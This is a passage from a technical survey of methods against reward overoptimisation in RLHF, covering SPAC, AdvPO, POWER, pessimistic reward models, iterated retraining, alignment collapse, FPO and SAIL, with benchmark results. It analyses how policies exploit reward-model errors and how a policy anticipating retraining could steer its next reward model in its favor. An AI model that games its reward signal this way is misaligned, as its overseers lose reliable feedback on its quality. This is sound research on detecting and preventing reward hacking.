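### SPAC keeps the alternation

RPO removes the opponent altogether. Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, prove a guarantee for a method that still takes turns, which makes it the closest theoretical relative of APO. Each round of the theoretical version of SPAC has two steps:

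$$f_t=\arg\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_j\big[f(x_j,y_j)-f(x_j,y'_j)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(f),\qquad \pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,\exp(f_t/\eta)$$

The critic $f_t$ is the reward model. It scores the current policy's responses $y_j$ as low as possible relative to baseline responses $y'_j$, while fitting the human preference pairs. The policy then shifts from its previous version towards responses with high scores.

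Earlier methods with provable guarantees used a lower bound on the score of every response, which nobody knows how to compute for a large neural network. SPAC needs a lower bound only on the policy's *average* score, which it can obtain by minimising a loss.

If the data cover the best policy, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ comparisons and $1/\sqrt T$ for $T$ rounds. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, not to the last policy. In the two-number example of APO's game, the policy never settles, but its excess lengths average about zero over a full cycle.

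Ji and colleagues ran a version on a seven-billion-parameter model that departs from the theorem in several ways. It combines both steps in one DPO-like loss on the policy. The theorem requires λ to grow with $\sqrt n$, but they found this numerically unstable, so they set λ to 1 and passed the score difference through a log-sigmoid, much as APO does. They trained for three rounds and evaluated each round's policy separately.

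With SPAC, the model's average over six benchmarks rose from 60.1 before training to 63.1, 64.4 and 64.5 in successive rounds. SPIN, which is SPAC with λ set to zero, reached 62.7 in its first round and fell to 60.6 by its third. This fits the result of APO's ablation without the human comparisons. But these benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions, and each result comes from one random seed, so the results are weak evidence about reward hacking.

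### Searching a smaller set

AdvPO, the method of Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, makes the inner problem exactly solvable by restricting the opponent. A reward model's last layer multiplies a vector of features $e(x,y)$ by a vector of weights φ. AdvPO keeps the features fixed and lets the opponent choose any weights close to the trained ones $\hat\phi$, where "close" depends on the training data:

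$$(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top M\,(\phi-\hat\phi)\le B,\qquad M=\sum e\,e^\top$$

The sum runs over all responses in the human pairs. If $g$ is the policy's average feature vector minus that of the reference responses, the policy's worst-case lead is

$$\hat\phi^\top g-\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$$

The first term is the ordinary lead. The second penalizes moving away from the references and, unlike a KL penalty, is larger in directions where the data are sparse. If the human pairs contain 100 times as much variation in one feature as in another, a move along the first is penalized a tenth as much as a move of the same size along the second.

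GPT-4 judged the trained policies, and people decided the cases where its verdict changed with the order of the answers. On 100 Reddit posts, AdvPO's summaries beat those of ordinary PPO 75% of the time and lost 18%. Much of that lead came from using reference summaries. Against a version of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%, and without them it beat ordinary PPO by only 45% to 39%. The opponent also can't change the features, so no choice of weights can distinguish a right boiling time from a wrong one if the features don't.

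POWER, the method by Rashidinejad and Tian, uses the same max-min form as RPO but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)+\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r]+\beta H_w(\pi)\Big),\qquad H_w(\pi)=-\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

Here $\pi'$ is the baseline and $w(y)$ is one over the response's length. The entropy term encourages varied responses without keeping the policy close to the starting policy, so the bound no longer grows with the distance between the starting policy and the policy to be matched. The objective again reduces to a preference loss plus a supervised loss, both divided by response length.

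POWER provably avoids the constructed failure in which the policy comes to favor a poor response that won by chance. It still fails in the opposite case, where a good response lost by chance, and ends more than 0.2 below the best policy. Pessimism can't correct for data that make a good response look worse than it is, so the full algorithm also needs shifting labels.

The average length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores over the four settings were 31.5 for DPO, 35.9 for POWER and 38.7 for POWER with the shifting labels. SimPO, which divides by length but has no supervised term, averaged 34.1. More than half of POWER's lead over DPO may therefore come from how it handles length.

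### A pessimistic reward model, then frozen

Xu and colleagues tested the reward-model step on its own by fine-tuning an ordinary reward model against best-of-64 sampling. At each step, they took the responses that the current reward model scored highest out of 64 and trained it to lower their scores relative to those of the reference policy's responses. The human pairs had ten times as much weight in training as this adversarial term. Selecting by the reward model's own score is the best selection rule for that model, so they didn't have to train a policy, which is the hardest part of the game.

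They then froze the reward model and ran PPO against it. With one-billion-parameter models and another language model as judge, the win rates against human-written summaries of Reddit posts were:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training collapsed with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. This is the most direct evidence that worst-case training makes a reward model harder to exploit. The best results in the two rows are nearly equal, so on this task pessimism replaced the KL penalty without improving on it. On film reviews, however, where the true reward was known, the pessimistic model scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty.

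The result also bears on how often a reward model needs updating. The reward model was trained only against best-of-64 sampling, which moves a policy at most about 3.2 nats from the reference policy. Without further updates, it resisted exploitation by a final policy 114 nats away. Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain this, since it covers only best-of-$n$ policies.

### When pessimism is unnecessary

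In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) study how much of this caution is needed. They measure success by the KL-penalised reward instead of the reward alone. By that measure, a pessimistic algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, whereas earlier analyses with the same coverage condition required $1/\epsilon^2$, a factor of 100 more at $\epsilon = 0.01$. They also prove that, under a KL penalty, the number of samples needed must grow as the data's coverage of the best policy gets worse.

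For penalties that grow faster than KL, they need neither pessimism nor a coverage condition. The egg-boiling example shows the reason. Under a KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its score, and at β = 1/3 the padded answer rises from 0.1% to 43.5%. Half the chi-squared divergence is a penalty of the faster-growing kind:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

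The probability then grows only linearly with the score. With the same β and the same reward model, the padded answer has a probability of 0.8% and the correct one 99.2%.

This works only if the preference data came from the reference policy, as Zhao and colleagues assume, because a policy that stays close to the reference policy then also stays close to the data. Rashidinejad and Tian drop this assumption, and a method with a chi-squared penalty is among those that fail in their lucky-response case.

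Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, reach a similarly fast rate without pessimism in a game between two policies, where human preferences need not reduce to a single score. They estimate the preferences once, by least squares, and then solve the game under a KL penalty. A version with alternating updates has a guarantee for its last policy, which SPAC lacks, with an added error proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. But the data must cover every response that either player might use against the other's best strategy, including C in the three-answer example.

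### From the theorems to an actual run

Zhang, Ton and colleagues criticise the order of optimisation in APO, arguing that the policy can still exploit a reward estimate because it maximises that estimate inside the minimum. Whether the order matters depends on the set of reward functions. Suppose there are only two candidates, one scoring answer X at +1 and Y at −1, the other the reverse, with a baseline at 0. If the reward model is chosen first, the best policy always gives the answer that scores +1, although that answer would score −1 under the other candidate. If the policy is chosen first, staying at the baseline gives the best worst-case score. The order no longer matters if the reward model can also be an average of the two candidates, because their equal average scores both answers at 0.

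Liu and colleagues assume a condition of this kind when they swap the order of the maximum and minimum. Equal values alone don't guarantee the same policy, because at the average of the two candidate reward functions, X, Y and the baseline all tie and the policy could choose any of them. Their KL penalty breaks such ties, so the policy trained against the worst reward function also solves the max-min problem. Neural networks of a fixed size may not satisfy the condition, because a single network may be unable to represent the average of two reward models.

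SPAC's theorem also assumes that the critic reaches its exact minimum in every round, which APO's single pass through the data doesn't ensure. APO returns the last policy, but SPAC's guarantee requires the mixture of policies.

The largest gap is in coverage. Liu and colleagues require the data to cover the baseline, and they meet this requirement easily by using preferred responses from the dataset as the baseline. APO's references came from GPT-4, while the human comparisons were between replies from Anthropic's 2022 models, so the theorems guarantee little about APO.

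Nobody compares the policy's new samples with anything, so they don't fill this gap. The reward-model step would lower C's score even if its true score were 3.

Finally, in the theorems the opponent chooses the worst function that the reward model can represent, whereas gradient descent starts from a trained network and finds a function nearby. Training may never reach the reward function that scores the padded answer at −1, even if that function fits the comparisons perfectly.

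## How repeated retraining can reinforce the reward model's errors

Iterated RLHF is the most direct way to fill this gap. People compare the policy's new responses before each retraining of the reward model. But the policy still determines which responses people see. Casper and colleagues warn that features the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, while features it underrates disappear. Errors can then accumulate, and they become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied responses.

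Even accurate labels may not correct the reward model's error about a feature that appears in almost every response. A pair is informative about a feature only if one response has it and the other doesn't. If half of the policy's responses are lists, half of all pairs compare a list with something else, but this falls to about 4% of pairs if 98% of responses are lists.

How quickly a policy loses variety depends partly on the reference policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies loops in which each round's policy supplies the next round's samples and may also become its reference policy. It uses a form of ΨPO that maximises the probability of beating a sampled response, minus a KL penalty. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the KL weight is 0.1, and the policy starts by giving each answer half the time. One round raises A's share to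 73%. If the reference policy stays fixed, A's share remains at 73% in later rounds. If each new policy becomes the reference, A's share rises to 88%, 95% and then 98%, although 40% of people still prefer B. Chen and colleagues prove that aggressive updates on the policy's own samples can cause this kind of collapse. Such updates can also cause endless oscillation when preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A).

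### The policy's influence on the next reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ are the parameters that best fit the labels on that policy's responses. If $J$ is the usual objective, the mean score minus the KL penalty, the leader's problem is

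$$\max_\theta F(\theta)=J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

A small change in the policy affects $F$ in two ways:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the "parameter-steering" term, accounts for how a change in the policy changes the training data, and therefore the reward model and its scores. PPO and similar methods omit this second term.

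To calculate the second term, Gauthier and colleagues use influence functions, a tool from statistics. An influence function estimates how far a model's fitted parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more:

$$\mathcal I(x,y)=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $H$ is the curvature of the total loss. An example that the model fits badly shifts the parameters a lot, and they move furthest in the directions that the rest of the data constrain least.

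A policy that takes the second term into account behaves as if its reward were

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\bar g\cdot\mathcal I(x,y)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the score over the policy's responses. The added term estimates how much training on this response would raise or lower the policy's scores in general.

This formula doesn't include true quality, so a policy trained to anticipate retraining could in principle learn responses that the next reward model scores wrongly in its favor. This can't happen on average if people give exact quality scores and the reward model fits them by least squares with a freely adjustable constant. Its errors then average zero on the policy's responses, so the policy's mean score after retraining equals its mean true quality. Pairwise comparisons don't give this guarantee, because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the constant undetermined.

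In other settings, foresight can cause harm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by making better predictions or by driving away users who are hard to predict. A learner that optimises only its immediate reward has no incentive to drive users away, since the benefit comes later. In the paper's simulations, adding an outer loop that repeatedly copied the most successful learners led to larger changes in the user base. Foresight therefore helps only if the later reward depends on what people want.

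### An error that accurate labels never correct

Ignoring the steering term during training can lead to a failure that Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse." They prove it occurs in a simple case with a linear reward model.

Suppose a response has two measurable features, useful detail and padding. True quality peaks at 10, with two units of detail and no padding. The reward model scores a response by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Its weights on detail and padding start in the ratio 4 to 3, so it wrongly rewards padding. If the policy is penalized for large values of either feature, its best response also has detail and padding in the ratio 4 to 3. When the reward model is retrained on an accurate label for that response, both weights rise or fall by the same proportion, depending on whether the total score was too low or too high, so their ratio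 never changes.

With the quality curve and cost from the paper's linear experiment, the loop settles on a response with about 2.7 units of detail and 2.1 of padding. Its true quality is only 2.4, but the reward model also scores it 2.4, so further labels on it change nothing. Labeling a response with two units of detail and no padding would immediately reveal the reward model's error, because that response has a true quality of 10 and a score of 1.1.

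*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* connects such loops to performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they are meant to predict. A reward model is "performatively stable" if retraining it after the policy has adapted gives the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is sufficiently well behaved and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO generally does not meet the second condition. A stable loop can also have a poor policy, as the one in the example does.

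The loop can also fail when retraining corrects the error that the policy was exploiting, because by then the policy may have moved to responses where the reward model has a different error. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as a continuing cycle, whereas in the linear example the same error survives every round.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

The remedy they propose, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), restores an approximate version of the missing term. The exact version requires inverting $H$, which is impractical for a large network. FPO instead estimates how training on a response would change that response's own score. With exact quality labels $U$ and a squared-error loss, the correction is

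$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

The policy's reward is the reward model's score plus γ times a correction. The correction is negative for an overrated response and positive for an underrated one, and it is larger when the score is more sensitive to training.

This version requires $U$ for every response, but if $U$ were available, the policy could train on it directly. A second version, called lookahead, therefore estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. In its simplest form, the correction is the new score minus the old one. Suppose retraining lowers the padded egg answer's score from 3 to 2 and leaves the correct answer at 1. With γ = 2, the padded answer's corrected score is 2 + 2 × (−1), or 0, so the correct answer, still at 1, now scores higher. The method assumes that a score that has just fallen is still too high.

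In a toy experiment with a small neural reward model, the standard policy approached the best action and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. The result held over five random seeds. However, this version of FPO uses the true quality, which was unavailable to the standard policy.

The ablations suggest simpler remedies. Widening the reward model's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the collapse under standard training. Keeping all labelled samples also let the standard policy approach the best action, but increasing the store from 1 to 500 samples did not reliably help. In this setting, then, the collapse came largely from using too small a reward model or discarding too much data.

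The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy and a frozen copy of the same model as the labeller. A response's quality was the average log-probability that this copy assigned to its tokens. At each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight short answers to one prompt and learned to imitate the one that scored highest, with or without the correction. The reward model then updated its final layer on a comparison between that answer and one from the frozen copy.

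Another language model compared the trained policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. FPO with access to the labeller's preferences beat standard training 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The lookahead version beat standard training 242 to 201, with 374 ties. If the lookahead and standard policies were equally good, a lead this large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time.

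The first result is hard to interpret because the labeller judged text by how likely the starting model was to produce it. FPO's correction may therefore have worked partly like a KL penalty, and the standard run had no explicit one. Some of the gain may also come from caution, since the judge's instructions penalised confident falsehoods and the FPO policy declined several questions in the published examples, including one whose answer was the United Arab Emirates. The comparisons also leave out the untrained model, so they do not show whether standard training made it worse.

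### What the theory assumes

The steering formula requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Each policy then has exactly one best-fitting reward model, and that model changes smoothly with the policy. The analysis also treats the reward model as fully trained before each policy update.

Neural networks do not generally satisfy the first assumption. Gauthier and colleagues checked the loss at 81 points during the toy experiment, and it curved downwards in at least one direction at every point. The policy gradients from the full and simplified corrections still pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. But this test did not compare either approximation with the actual effect of retraining.

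In the language-model run, the lookahead estimate correctly identified whether the reward model was overrating or underrating an answer relative to the comparison answer for 93% of candidate answers. The estimate was therefore informative, even though the gain on TruthfulQA was small.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests the loop over four rounds. A seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a new proxy on the labels and used PPO to train the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly every setting with eight random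 seeds, more than most experiments on updated reward models used.

They varied three choices between rounds:

| Choice | Options | Most robust option |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Latest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model, average of all, lowest score from any, or one model with averaged weights | No clear winner with small reward models |
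| Policy's starting point | Original model, latest policy, or a blend of the last round's start and end | Original model |

When each round used all the comparisons and a fresh policy, the proxy's scores moved closer to the gold model's every time. The improvement slowed after the third round, and some reward hacking remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance for every method of combining the comparisons.

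Keeping every comparison helped most between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all comparisons had four times as much data as the one trained only on the latest round. A reward model trained on a fixed-size sample that included old comparisons did only slightly better than the one trained on the latest round, so most of the advantage probably came from having more data rather than from keeping corrections of old mistakes.

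Combining the small reward models worked little better than using only the latest one. But when each model had 160 million parameters, averaging their scores and taking the lowest score both worked considerably better, and by the fourth round both methods came close to the results of keeping all the data.

The policy's starting point in each round made the clearest difference to whether it recovered from exploiting the reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round exploited the reward model again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With the same method of sampling comparisons, policies that restarted from the original model improved every round. The researchers attribute the failure to a loss of variety during prolonged training. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady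 gains on average but did not fix the worst runs. A better reward model is therefore not always enough to repair a policy that has already exploited an earlier one.

Restarting repeats some of the same policy training every round and discards real progress along with the damage. The very weak KL penalty also made severe reward hacking more likely than a stronger one would have, so the advantage of restarting may be smaller in practice.

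### Putting the reward model first

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, reverse the order of the Stackelberg game. The reward model is the leader, and the policy that is best for it is the follower. The reward model must then predict preferences between responses from its own best policy:

$$\min_r\;\mathbb E_{y_w,\,y_l\sim\pi_r^*}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

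As in DPO, they write the reward model's scores through the policy's probabilities, which turns the two levels into one. Let $f$ be the negative of the DPO loss on a pair. The gradient is

$$\mathbb E[\nabla f]+\mathbb E\big[f\,\nabla\log\big(\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first part is the ordinary DPO gradient, averaged over fresh responses. The second accounts for the policy's effect on its own training data and makes low-loss pairs more common. Ding and colleagues interpret this as encouraging exploration, because the loss is lowest when the two responses differ clearly. But it also favours pairs that are easy to predict, like a recommender that drives away unpredictable users, so accounting for the policy's effect on its data does not by itself make the incentive good.

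SAIL can also generate its own labels by mixing the original preferences with the policy's implicit ones. In tests with Llama 3 8B, an automated judge preferred the ordinary DPO policy's answers to the dataset's preferred answers 39.1% of the time. The figure was 50.4% for a policy trained with self-labelled samples and 47.2% for one trained with labels from a separate reward model. But that reward model scored the policy trained with its labels much higher than the self-labelled one (2,587 to 2,051), which may be a mild case of reward hacking.

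Ding and colleagues compared SAIL mainly with ordinary DPO, not with iterative versions, so fresh samples alone may explain much of SAIL's gain over DPO. In their experiments with a smaller model, training became unstable and performance fell when self-labelled responses made up more than 30% of the data.

### Fresh labels and reference pairs

APO and GAD pair the policy's responses with references and always label the reference as better, which avoids one weakness of iterated RLHF. Even if 98% of the policy's responses are lists, nearly every pair still compares a list with something else, provided few references are lists. In the example with detail and padding, a good reference would reveal the error, which the policy's own responses could never do.

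The steering analysis also applies differently to APO. In iterated RLHF, the reward model minimises its prediction error while the policy maximises the reward model's score, but in APO's written objective the reward model minimises the same quantity that the policy maximises. Once the reward model reaches its minimum, a small permitted change in its parameters has no first-order effect on that quantity, so the steering term vanishes and the ordinary policy gradient is complete. This holds only approximately in practice, because APO substitutes the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the reward model for a single pass.

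FPO's lookahead correction would be risky with reference pairs. Each update tends to lower the scores of all the policy's responses, including any that are better than their references. The correction would then penalise those better responses again because their scores had fallen.

The results on capacity and data retention probably carry over. A reward model that can't separate padding from useful detail will make the same compromise under either kind of label. Keeping old samples protects against forgetting in both loops, and APO's continued reward model discarded its old policy samples and failed in the third round. It should also remain difficult to recover a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model, since that difficulty arises in the policy and not in the labels. This is a good reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint after detecting reward hacking, especially in methods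 such as GAD that never restart the policy.

The steady improvement over four rounds is less likely to carry over to APO, because APO reuses the same human comparisons in every round, while in those experiments the number of labelled comparisons grew from 1,000 to 4,000. One compromise is to keep the references but let a judge's label favour either side, much as in the language-model experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.
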